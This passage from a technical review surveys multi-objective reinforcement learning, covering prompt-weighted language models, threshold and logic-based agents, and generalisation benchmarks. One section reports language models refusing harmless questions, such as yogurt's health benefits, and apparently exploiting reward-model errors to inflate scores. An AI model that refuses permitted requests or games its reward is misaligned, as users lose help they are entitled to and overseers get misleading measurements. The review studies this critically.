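RiC is close to MORvS(P), the supervised method for robots that takes a target return as input, and has the same weakness. At a new weight, the formula has to set targets that are both attainable and ambitious. If it interpolated linearly between A and B, the target at equal weights would be (5.5, 5.5), and a model capable of (7, 7) might reach only that lower target. The formula also requires the range of each reward in advance.

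### MOC: reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put the weights themselves into the prompt and train one model by reinforcement learning. This is the language-model version of a weight-conditioned policy. Their method, MOC (Multi-Objective Control), repeats four steps:

1. The program draws prompts and weight vectors, and writes each objective's weight in front of the prompt.
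2. The model replies, and the reward models score the replies.
3. The program computes two training signals. One raises the weighted reward, and the other penalises a mismatch between the rewards and the weights.
4. It chooses how much each signal should count, aiming for an update that improves both, and adjusts the model with PPO.

The penalty uses the weights as targets for the rewards. MOC rescales each reward to (r − mean)/(2 × standard deviation) + 1, using running averages, then applies the penalty if the mean squared distance from the weights exceeds 0.1. An average reward becomes 1, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a reward one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0 to two standard deviations below. The target is therefore never above the average reward. The penalty seems to help by holding back the objectives that the user cares less about, which keeps replies at different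 weights distinct.

He and colleagues removed each signal in turn from a version based on Qwen2.5-7B. They measured control with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the requested weights with the order of the achieved trade-offs. Tau is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if the order is random. The full method reached a hypervolume of 10.9 and a tau of 0.96. Without the penalty, these fell to 6.3 and 0.56. With the penalty alone, they were 1.9 and 0.02, so the penalty improves control only when combined with the weighted reward.

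### MOC at weights between its training weights

The main experiments use Llama 2-7B and prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. Two GPT-2-based reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness, and a classifier scores humour. MOC trains on eleven weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, separately for humour with helpfulness and for harmlessness with helpfulness.

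For the test, He and colleagues drew four groups of random whole numbers from 1 to 100 and divided each number by 100 to get the weight on the first objective. They plotted each group's average rewards. MOC's results dominated RiC's in most cases, and MOC's rewards followed the order of the requested weights. The table gives hypervolume, with Kendall's tau in brackets.

| Objectives | Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
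|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | MOC | 17.0 (1.0) | 19.7 (1.0) | 17.4 (1.0) | 19.0 (1.0) |
| Humour and helpfulness | RiC | 16.7 (0.8) | 16.3 (0.8) | 16.3 (1.0) | 16.6 (1.0) |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | MOC | 15.0 (1.0) | 14.1 (1.0) | 13.3 (1.0) | 15.6 (1.0) |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | RiC | 9.5 (0.6) | 10.4 (0.8) | 9.3 (0.8) | 9.7 (1.0) |

MOC has a large lead on harmlessness and helpfulness. On humour and helpfulness, its lead in hypervolume ranges from 2% to 21%. The tau values are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests only five weights per group. Putting five well-separated weights in the right order doesn't require fine control, so the perfect tau values are weak evidence of it.

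He and colleagues define an unseen preference as any valid weight vector that isn't in the training set. They state that their test measures interpolation, because the training set includes the corners of the simplex and every valid weight vector therefore lies within its convex hull. They call extrapolation "mathematically inapplicable" to valid weights in their formulation, but this follows from their choice to train on the corners.

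The test weights are also never more than 0.05 from a training weight, so the paper's claim that MOC handles preferences that "significantly differ" from those in training is too strong. One in ten of the possible draws is a training weight, and a list of sample replies at "unseen" weights includes (0.60, 0.40), which MOC trained on. Even at an untrained weight such as 0.43, the prompt may contain little that is new to the model beyond an extra digit.

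He et al. also report no clear degradation at unseen weights, but the hypervolumes can't establish this. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume is higher at the random weights (13.3 to 15.6) than at the training weights (10.2). He et al. warn against this comparison because the random weights leave parts of the front uncovered, but that would lower the hypervolume. Another difference, such as the reference point, must have raised it. Comparing the rewards at a weight of 0.43 with those at 0.4 and 0.5 would be a more direct check.

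Control was weaker with three objectives. Over eleven weight vectors, MOC's average tau was 0.66, with 0.83 for harmlessness and 0.51 for helpfulness, while RiC's average was 0.33. Some of this decline may come from the task itself. Even an ideal model might not reach a tau of 1, because the best reply for a given weight on helpfulness also depends on how the user divides the remaining weight between harmlessness and humour.

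### When training rarely visits the ends of the range

Lee and colleagues come closer to withholding part of the weight range. They draw training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters control whether most draws fall near the centre of the simplex or near its corners. About 0.2% of draws give either objective more than 0.9 of the weight when both parameters are 5, compared with about 41% when both are 0.5. They test at eleven evenly spaced weights, including the corners.

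Training near the centre was enough to produce a good front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humour and helpfulness, and training near the corners restored it. The three-policy example suggests one reason for the collapse. With both parameters at 5, about 71% of the draws fall between 1/3 and 2/3, where C is best. Always producing C is therefore right most of the time, so training does little to make the model's output depend on the weights.

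Differences in how strongly the objectives conflict may explain why only one pair collapsed. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models agree on which of two replies is better; chance agreement would be 50%. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness and helpfulness agree 26% of the time, and humour and helpfulness 38%. When the conflict is strong, even a small change in the weights changes which reply is best, so the model gets a clearer training signal.

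During training, MAESTRO shifts its Dirichlet distribution over weights towards those at which the model currently scores worst. This resembles the worst-case policy iteration that Alegre and colleagues found inadequate, but MAESTRO limits how concentrated the distribution can become, so training never narrows to a single weight vector.

The next table shows the weighted reward for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, at the eleven test weights, averaged over five seeds. The highest score is the lowest score plus the gap that Lee and colleagues report. Panacea is another single model that takes the weights as input, but through its internal layers.

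| Method | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| RiC | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 |

At its best weight, Rewarded Soups beats MAESTRO. That weight is probably a corner, where Rewarded Soups uses a model trained on one objective. Its mean score is 26% lower than MAESTRO's, so it must score much lower at other weights. Averaging parameters gives usable compromises, but a model trained on the compromises does considerably better. The gap between highest and lowest scores is a poor measure of fairness to users, because even the ideal agent for A, B and C scores 10 at the corners and 7 in the middle.

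Putting weights in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to them. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, which learns only from which of two sampled replies has the higher weighted reward. The reimplemented model's replies barely changed with the weights, even after extra training. The original MO-ODPO paper reports a well-spread front with a larger model and full fine-tuning, so the lack of variation may be specific to Lee and colleagues' smaller set-up. MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point on a summarisation task where the two reward models ranked replies almost independently. This is less clearly a failure, because training a separate model for each weight also produced little spread.

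### Objectives that training left out

A prompt can name an objective that the model never trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, prompted it for humour and helpfulness instead, and scored its replies on the new pair. They also tested the reverse. The transferred models' scores traced most of a Pareto front and covered a range four to five times as wide as the original model's with the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow preferences stated in the prompt.

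The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because both pairs include helpfulness. The instructions describe helpfulness as thorough and detailed, and humour as brief and casual. The humour classifier also rewards short, casual replies. A model that shortens its answers as the weight on helpfulness falls could score higher on humour even if the meaning of "humorous" had no effect on its answers. Replacing "humorous" with a made-up word would show how much of the range comes from helpfulness alone.

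Rame and colleagues tested left-out rewards in image captioning. They fine-tuned a separate network on each of five measures of overlap with human captions, then averaged between one and five of these networks and scored every average on all five measures. Each added network widened the range of measures on which the average did well. However, the five measures are closely related, and the starting network had already been trained on one of them. Each new objective also requires fine-tuning another network, so the method extends to new objectives with little extra training, but not zero-shot.

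*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a small Llama model on pairs of objectives from a reward model with 19 outputs. It then scores the model on five objectives, three of which were absent from training. This test can show whether training harms qualities that were not optimised, but not whether a user could steer the model towards one of them.

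### Testing with the reward models used in training

A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning raises its score by any means that works, including by exploiting the model's errors. Suppose a helpful answer has a true quality of 5 and scores 5, while a polite refusal has a true quality of 2 but scores 7 because refusals often won in the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning will favour the refusal. If the same reward model also scores the test, the result appears to improve from 5 to 7 while true quality falls from 5 to 2.

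In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models trained on HH-RLHF refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" when harmlessness had a high weight. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different one, which none of the methods had used in training, penalised them.

Lee and colleagues rescored every method's existing replies with held-out reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, but RiC's front collapsed. They suggest that RiC had learned to match its own reward models instead of the qualities those models were supposed to measure. On HH-RLHF, every method's results got worse in the half of the front that favours harmlessness. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison, because refusing is usually correct there. Held-out reward models aren't a complete solution, since models trained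 on similar human comparisons may share the same faults.

This problem especially affects tests of control, because the user's weight multiplies the reward model's error, as it does errors in successor features. If a model refuses more often as the harmlessness weight rises, its harmlessness score will rise steadily, and Kendall's tau will equal 1, the value for perfect control.

MOC's results on harmlessness and helpfulness carry this risk. He and colleagues used a GPT-2 harmlessness model of the same kind and prompts from the same dataset, and they scored MOC with the reward models used to train it. They acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Their sample replies don't show needless refusals. With a weight of 0.91 on harmlessness, for example, MOC still directly answers a question about a comic-book hero. But another sample shows how hard it is to judge helpfulness.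 A user asks which fruits are good for someone with low potassium, and MOC, with a weight of 0.97 on helpfulness, lists bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes. He and colleagues prefer this to RiC's advice to consult a doctor, because it gives the requested list. However, berries, apples and grapes contain relatively little potassium and are often recommended to people who need to limit it.

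## Requests that are not weighted sums: thresholds and logical formulas

The robots and chatbots described so far all take instructions as weights, but weights cannot express every ordinary request. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper about serving people with different values, gives this as the reason many methods use nonlinear scoring rules, which are harder to learn but closer to what people want.

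### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose an agent can learn A = (10, 1) and B = (1, 10) as before, but the only compromise is now D = (4, 4). Neither A nor B dominates D, so D is on the Pareto front. As with the compromise at (5, 5), no weight makes D the best choice, because the better of A and B always scores at least 5.5 and D scores 4.

Now a user asks for as much as possible on the first objective, with at least 4 on the second. A fails because it earns only 1 on the second. B and D both pass, but D is the best single policy for this request because it earns 4 on the first objective, while B earns only 1.

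Randomising between A and B helps only if the user cares about averages. A coin flip between them averages (5.5, 5.5), which beats D on both objectives, but half the runs use A and miss the threshold. A biased coin that picks A two-thirds of the time averages (7, 4), which meets the threshold, but two-thirds of the runs miss it.

The scalarised expected return applies the user's rule to the average returns, while the expected scalarised return applies the rule to each run and then averages the results. The two scores are equal for weighted sums but can favour different policies for thresholds, so researchers have to specify which one a test uses.

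### One network for all thresholds

Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, trained a single network that takes thresholds as input instead of weights. The user puts the objectives in order and sets a minimum for each one except the last, which the agent maximises. The agent then chooses an action as follows:

1. For each action, the network estimates the return on every objective.
2. The program lowers any estimate above its threshold to the threshold itself, min(Qᵢ, tᵢ), so exceeding a threshold earns nothing extra.
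3. It compares the actions on the first objective in the order. If several tie, it compares those on the next objective, and so on.

The request above puts the second objective first, with a threshold of 4. Suppose three actions lead to A, B and D. Their values on that objective, capped at 4, are 1, 4 and 4. B and D tie, so the rule picks D because it is better on the remaining objective. If the user instead asks for 12, which no policy can reach, the rule picks B, which comes closest.

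Training must also change, because ordinary Q-learning would estimate each objective's return as if the agent were going to maximise that objective alone from the next step on. In Deep Sea Treasure, the time estimate would be based on the submarine heading for the nearest treasure, however valuable a treasure the user wants. gTLO therefore considers only next actions that meet the earlier thresholds, if any such actions exist. Dornheim found that without this restriction, the overoptimistic estimates badly damaged learning.

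The main test was the original version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which an agent that maximises a weighted sum will choose either the nearest or the most valuable of the ten treasures, never the other eight. The agents saw the game as images and trained for 250,000 steps.

| Method | Hypervolume (maximum 1,155) | Share of the front found |
|---|---|---|
| One network, weights as input | 762 | 0.20 |
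| One network, thresholds as input (gTLO) | 1,154.6 | 0.98 |
| gTLO with a separate network per threshold | 1,150 | 0.98 |
| dTLQ, an older method with separate networks | 908 | 0.66 |

The single gTLO network first found the whole front after about 61,000 steps. The separate networks needed about 142,000, even though they had the advantage of ten thresholds that Dornheim calculated from the known treasure values.

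These results show that one network can learn policies that weights cannot select, but they provide little evidence about unseen thresholds. Dornheim drew the training thresholds from 100 evenly spaced values between 0.5 and 100 and describes no held-out ones. A new threshold between two of these values would usually lead to the same treasure as its neighbours. For example, every threshold from 50 up to just below 74 leads to the treasure worth 74. Removing all thresholds between 24 and 50 from training would be a harder test, because only those thresholds lead to the treasure worth 50.

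The few misses suggest that training coverage matters here too. In one run out of ten, gTLO failed to find the treasures worth 2 and 3. Each of these treasures is the target for only one of the 100 training thresholds, so the agent had little practice at finding either.

Dornheim also tested gTLO on a simulation of deep drawing, a process that presses sheet metal into a cup. The agent sets the force on the metal's edge five times per episode, aiming for even walls and low material use, while friction varies at random between episodes. gTLO reached the highest hypervolume. The weight-based network found no solutions in the middle of the front even after 10,000 episodes, four times as many as gTLO had in the same comparison. In plots from one training run, gTLO's results followed the order of the thresholds more closely than those of separately trained networks. This is better evidence than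 hypervolume that gTLO responds to the thresholds it is given.

gTLO compares each threshold only with the return still to come. Suppose the threshold is 4, the agent has already earned 3, and an action would earn 2 more. The total of 5 would meet the threshold, but gTLO compares 2 with 4 and treats it as unmet. The method therefore works only for tasks of finite length in which the thresholded reward arrives at the last step. Treasure value fits this condition, but fuel use would not.

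The estimates are also averages. If an action led to A or B with equal probability, its expected return would be (5.5, 5.5). gTLO would prefer it to D even though half the runs would miss the threshold, which could be a serious failure if the threshold is a safety limit.

### A nonlinear score with weights inside it

More recently, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, trained one policy with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. The basic Tchebycheff score measures how far each return falls short of an ideal point z, multiplies the shortfalls by the user's weights and takes the largest:

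maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ).

Lower scores are better, so with z = (10, 10) and equal weights, D is best with a score of 3, while A and B each score 4.5. The smooth version replaces the maximum with a function that changes gradually.

Kubo and colleagues derive their method from how often a policy visits each state and action, which determines the policy's average returns. A policy that randomises between A and B would therefore still beat D, with a score of 2.25. The method suits users who care about average returns, but not a user who needs 4 on the second objective in every run.

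The most relevant result for generalisation is that the policy at any finite stage of training changes continuously with the preference. This avoids the jumps that weighted sums produce, which should make it easier for a network to interpolate between training preferences. On eight MO-Gymnasium tasks, the method had the best average hypervolume rank among recent methods and strong expected utility. Neither measure separates performance on preferences close to the training ones from performance on distant ones. The weights select only among scores of this one form, so a hard threshold would still be a new kind of request.

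### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

Some users care about which outcome they get rather than how much of each objective they get. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must reach one of several goals. With their method, an agent that has learned a few such tasks can solve any logical combination of them without further training.

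One experiment has four rooms in a square, with a goal in each. Task T rewards the two top rooms and task L the two left rooms. A user might want a room that is top or left but not both (exclusive-or), which only the top-right and bottom-left rooms satisfy. No weighted sum of T and L can express this request, because the top-left room satisfies both tasks and so always earns at least as much as any other room.

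Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information either, because they record only the value of heading for the best available goal. If the agent stands beside the top-right room, its value for T doesn't show how to reach the top-left one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s when heading for goal g. Ending at any other goal brings a large penalty, so the agent learns a route to every goal, including those the current task doesn't reward.

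The agent can then combine the stored values separately for each goal and action:

- "T or L" takes the larger value, max(Q̄_T, Q̄_L).
- "T and L" takes the smaller value, min(Q̄_T, Q̄_L).
- "Not T" takes (Q̄_all + Q̄_none) − Q̄_T, where Q̄_all is the value if every goal were desirable and Q̄_none the value if none were.

For example, suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, a desired goal gives 2 and an undesired goal gives −0.1. The agent starts 4 steps from the top-left goal, 10 from the top-right, 8 from the bottom-left and 14 from the bottom-right. The table shows the values of the best first move towards each goal.

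| Goal | T | L | T or L | T and L | Not (T and L) | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top-right | 1.0 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom-left | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bottom-right | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 |

The last column is the smaller of the "T or L" and "Not (T and L)" values. Its highest value is 1.2, so the agent goes to the bottom-left room and skips the nearer top-left one.

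Two base tasks are enough for all 16 possible sets of desired rooms. In general, K base tasks allow up to 2^(2^K) combinations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent on images from a video game, once to collect blue objects and once to collect squares. Without further training, the agent could then collect objects that were blue or square, only blue squares, or objects with exactly one of the two properties.

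### What the algebra assumes

The proof assumes that all tasks share the same environment, that every action has a deterministic outcome, and that future rewards are not discounted. Tasks may differ only in their rewards at the goals. For the full logic to work, each goal's reward must also take one of two values, which mark the goal as desired or not.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that the agent doesn't need the base tasks under these conditions. The route to a given goal is the same in every task, and only the reward at the end differs. Every value in the table is therefore the value for either a desired goal or an undesired one. An agent can learn these two sets of values, work out which goals satisfy the request, and look up the right value for each.

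The algebra generalises so well because the agent has already practised reaching every goal in a new combination. As with successor features, it handles the combination by exact arithmetic rather than by a network's extrapolation.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the two approaches in grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both learned the best policies, but the lookup method needed less training. In the video game, both reached similar final returns, and the lookup method again needed less training in total. Learning extra base tasks didn't improve the final result.

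The algebra can fail when actions have random results. Suppose that a user wants either of two goals, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | Chance of reaching goal 1 | Chance of reaching goal 2 | Chance of reaching either |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

X is the best action because it always reaches one of the goals. But an agent that evaluates one goal at a time gives X a value of only 0.5 and picks Y or Z. In this example, each non-empty set of goals has a different best action. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this can happen with any number of goals, so in the worst case the number of policies to learn grows exponentially with the number of goals.

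How much this matters in practice depends on the environment. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the agent slip in random directions in their four-room grid, the combined policies stayed optimal or nearly optimal. In tests with 16 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that both methods did well when slips were rare but fell further short of the optimum as slips became more common. The original method declined faster, probably because it combines several imperfect estimates and each operation passes errors on to the next.

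### Adding order and time

The Boolean algebra can describe where an agent should end up, but not "fetch coffee, then go to the office". Linear temporal logic, usually shortened to LTL, adds operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example,

F(red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue

means "reach red and later green, and never touch blue". The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". To apply such a formula, a program must detect at each step which of its events are true.

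Skill Machines, an extension of the Boolean task algebra, breaks a formula into stages and gives each stage a Boolean combination of learned skills. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested it on four tasks in a simulated office, such as delivering coffee before collecting the mail. Agents using the original combination rule, the lookup method and extra base tasks reached almost the same success rates. The lookup method mainly reduced the time needed to combine the skills.

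An agent that considers only the current stage of a task can make a later stage impossible. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also contains a green square and the other a red one. An agent told to reach blue and then green may enter the wrong room if it considers only the first stage. When the second colour was equally likely to be green or red, such an agent succeeded half the time.

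LTL2Action instead gives the agent the whole formula and rewrites it after every step to describe only what remains to be done. Once the agent reaches red, F(red ∧ F green) becomes F green. The agent earns 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false. A graph neural network that follows the formula's tree structure turns the remaining formula into an input for the policy.

### Longer formulas than in training

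Vaezipoor and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated formulas in a 7 × 7 grid of letters. In ordered tasks, the agent completes several sequences of letters in parallel. Avoidance tasks also forbid certain letters at each stage. There were over 5 × 10³⁹ possible ordered tasks and 970 million avoidance tasks, so most test formulas were new even when they came from the training distribution. New formulas from that distribution are a mild test of generalisation, as are random weights.

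They also tested formulas larger than any in training, which were therefore certain to be new. For avoidance tasks, they raised the maximum depth (the length of a sequence) from 3 to 6, or the number of parallel sequences from 2 to 3. For ordered tasks, they raised the depth from 5 to 15, or the number of sequences from 4 to 12. The longest formulas had 210 symbols, compared with 75 in training.

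| Method | Avoidance: training sizes | Avoidance: deeper | Avoidance: more sequences | Ordered: training sizes | Ordered: deeper | Ordered: more sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action, pretrained graph network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network with rewriting | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network without rewriting | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
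| One stage at a time | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These figures are average rewards. Ordered tasks have no rules to break, so their average rewards are also success rates. In avoidance tasks, an average reward of 0.64 could mean anything from 64% success, with the remaining runs timing out, to 82% success, with the remaining runs breaking a rule.

Tripling the depth of ordered tasks barely affects LTL2Action, while the recurrent network's score falls from 1.00 to 0.29. The recurrent network processes the formula as a string of symbols, and the drop suggests that it performs badly on strings longer than those in training. Rewriting the formula also makes depth easier to handle, because each completed stage shortens it until it is as short as the training formulas.

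Adding a third avoidance sequence causes the largest drop for LTL2Action, from 0.97 to 0.64, and a similar drop for the one-stage method, from 0.88 to 0.58. The agent must avoid letters from three sequences at once, although it never trained with more than two. The task itself is also harder with three sequences, so measuring how much of the drop is a failure to generalise would require a comparison with an agent trained on three.

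All these tests use the same 12 letters. A letter absent from training would have no place in the network's input, much as a third objective would have none in a network built for two weights. Vaezipoor and colleagues report early signs that describing letters by their features could solve this, but say the approach needs more work.

### Turning new formulas into familiar sequences

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, avoid giving the network a formula at all:

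1. In training, the agent receives random sequences of events to reach and events to avoid. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for triggering a forbidden event. The sequences get longer and harder as it improves.
2. At test time, a program converts the user's formula into a Büchi automaton, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next.
3. The program finds the paths through the diagram that satisfy the formula and writes each one as a sequence of events to reach and avoid.
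4. The agent estimates how well it could complete each sequence from its current position and follows the best one.

Suppose the request is to reach green or yellow without touching blue. This gives two sequences, one that reaches green and one that reaches yellow, both while avoiding blue. If blue lies in front of green, the agent should choose yellow.

The conversion can make a complicated formula much simpler for the network. One of the test formulas is

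((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) ⇒ F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i),

where ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies". It requires the agent to visit e, f and g in order if it touches a, b, c or d before reaching h. But the agent can satisfy it by reaching h without touching any of those four letters, and then reaching i. The formula has an unusual structure, yet this solution is a two-step sequence of the kind used in training.

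Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in three environments, with 500 runs for each of five seeds. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot moves between coloured zones, and in FlatWorld, several events can be true at once. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method, trains policies for individual events and combines them by searching the automaton. The table gives the average success rate over the formulas in each environment, with the lowest in brackets.

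| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 formulas) | 0.62 (0.41) | 0.94 (0.82) | 0.99 (0.97) |
| ZoneEnv (6 formulas) | 0.62 (0.14) | 0.87 (0.85) | 0.93 (0.90) |
| FlatWorld (5 formulas) | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.86) |

LTL2Action had handled much deeper formulas almost perfectly in LetterWorld, the same grid of letters. Its lower scores here suggest that new structure can be harder for it than extra length, though the training runs also differed. LTL2Action's results varied widely between seeds, especially in FlatWorld. DeepLTL's lowest score, 0.86, is on a FlatWorld formula that LTL2Action satisfied only 7% of the time.

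DeepLTL can also follow formulas for tasks that never end, such as "keep visiting blue and green". LTL2Action gets no useful reward for these, because no finite run can prove them true or false. On six such formulas, DeepLTL completed 1.3 to 2.6 times as many cycles per run as GCRL-LTL.

A list of complex formulas mixes several sources of difficulty, so it is hard to tell which one caused a low score. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes tests that vary sequence length, the number of possible events and environment complexity. It also takes eight formulas from earlier work and adds eight with longer sequences and more forbidden events.

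An agent following a logical formula can also make a trade-off that the formula does not state. DeepLTL discounts later rewards so that the agent finishes quickly, and Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that this may slightly lower the chance of success. With γ = 0.998, for example, a route that takes 100 steps and succeeds 95% of the time has a discounted value of about 0.78. A route that takes 200 steps and succeeds 99% of the time has a value of about 0.66, so the agent prefers the faster, riskier one. The balance between speed and the chance of success is fixed in training, and the user cannot change it by rewriting the formula.

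## New environments as well as new weights

Almost every agent discussed so far was tested on new weights in the environment where it had trained. But owners also move their robots to new places, and an agent that follows its weights perfectly on a laboratory floor can fail to follow them on ice, even when it trained on those same weights.

The same weights may call for a different policy in a new environment. In the three-policy example at the start, if a new floor lowers C from (7, 7) to (6, 6), the best choice at w = 0.4 changes from C to B = (1, 10).

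A policy may also stop earning the returns it earned in training. Suppose the fast gait that earned A = (10, 1) makes the robot slip on ice, so that it now earns only (2, 1). At w = 0.9 the agent still chooses that gait, and the user gets 1.9. The slower gait that earned C would have given the user 7 if it still worked on ice.

### A separate front for every environment

In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) describe changes in the environment with a context, a set of parameters such as gravity or friction that stays fixed during an episode. States and actions have the same form in every context, but the starting states, dynamics and rewards can differ. Each context therefore has its own Pareto front.

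An agent that can observe the context can treat it as part of the state, which makes the problem ordinary multi-objective learning with a larger state. *AMOR* (2025), a character-control system, does this by giving its policy a context vector along with the weights.

The harder case is a hidden context. For methods that collect policies, Teoh and colleagues set the goal of finding every policy that is undominated in at least one context. For methods that use weights, the goal is the policy with the highest average utility over contexts,

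π_w = argmax_π E_c[w · V_c^π],

where V_c^π is the return vector of policy π in context c. Suppose that C earns (7, 7) on one floor and (6, 6) on the other, and both floors are equally likely. At w = 0.4, C averages 6.5 and B averages 6.4, so an agent that must commit to one of them should pick C, although B is better on the second floor. An agent that works out which floor it is on and chooses accordingly averages 6.7.

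An agent could work out how slippery the floor is from how far its foot slides after a push, but this requires some memory. In four of their domains, Teoh and colleagues therefore give the agent its two previous states and actions along with the current state. Two time steps may reveal a slippery floor, but they seem unlikely to reveal much about the 30 body masses and damping values that vary in the humanoid domain.

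### Six domains with varied parameters

The benchmark adapts five existing tasks and adds LavaGrid, a maze on an 11 × 11 grid.

| Domain | Objectives | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Safe landing, stability, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines | Gravity, wind, turbulence, engine power, starting position |
| Hopper | Speed, torso height, energy | Body masses, joint damping, floor friction |
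| HalfCheetah | Speed, energy | Body masses, floor friction |
| Humanoid | Speed, energy | Body masses, joint damping |
| Super Mario Bros. | Moving forward, coins, game score | Which of 32 stages the agent plays |
| LavaGrid | Avoiding lava, saving time | Layout, and how much each of three goals is worth |

Teoh and colleagues tested eight algorithms with five seeds each, though not every algorithm can run in every domain. The algorithms were Envelope Q-learning, GPI-LS, GPI-PD, PG-MORL, PCN, CAPQL and two versions of MORL/D. PCN takes a target return as input, CAPQL is a multi-objective version of the standard algorithm SAC, and MORL/D trains a population of policies. The runs took more than 1,700 days of computing in total.

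After every training episode, the program drew new environment parameters at random, a technique called domain randomisation. The test environments mostly use values at the ends of the parameter ranges. Hopper's "hard" environment, for example, combines a slippery floor, loose joints and very unevenly distributed body mass.

Only one environment, a Mario stage, was withheld from training. The others lie within the training range, but random sampling rarely produces environments near its corners. The hard Hopper environment, for example, sets seven parameters. If each lies in the outer tenth of its range, a uniform draw will put all seven in those same tenths about once in ten million episodes. An environment can therefore be within the training range even though the agent has never trained in anything like it, as can also happen with weights near a corner of the simplex.

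### Ratios that make environments comparable

A lower hypervolume on ice could mean that the agent copes badly, or just that no agent can run fast there. To separate the two, Teoh and colleagues divide the agent's result by the best result attainable in the same environment. They first rescale each return using the lowest and highest values on that environment's best front,

(Vᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

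and then compute the normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio,

NHGR = hypervolume of the agent's rescaled front / hypervolume of the best rescaled front.

A second measure, the expected utility generalisation ratio (EUGR), is calculated the same way but uses utility and omits the rescaling. When the best front is unknown, it is estimated from specialist agents trained only in that environment.

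These ratios solve the problem of comparing environments, but neither measures whether the agent follows its weights. NHGR ignores the weights because hypervolume does. EUGR includes test weights, but for each one it scores the best of all the agent's return vectors, not the one that the agent produced for that weight. The five agents from the earlier comparison of measures show the effect:

| Agent | NHGR | EUGR |
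|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | 1 | 1 |
| Without C | 0 | 0.97 |
| Fails at the end | 1 | 1 |
| Constant (always C) | 1 | 0.88 |

The reversed agent, which gives users the opposite of what they ask for, gets a perfect score on both.

The constant agent gets a perfect NHGR because of the rescaling. A has the lowest return on the second objective, so it becomes (1, 0), and its rectangle has no area. B becomes (0, 1) and also adds no area, so only C affects the score. The distortion is milder on a front with many policies, because only the extremes drop out completely, but policies near the ends always contribute little.

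### Low scores even in familiar environments

The next table shows the algorithm with the highest mean NHGR in each domain, with GPI-LS for comparison.

| Domain | Best algorithm | NHGR | EUGR | NHGR of GPI-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | GPI-LS | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Hopper | MORL/D with adaptive weights | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| HalfCheetah | MORL/D with adaptive weights | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
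| Humanoid | MORL/D | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Super Mario Bros. | GPI-LS | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| LavaGrid | MORL/D | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

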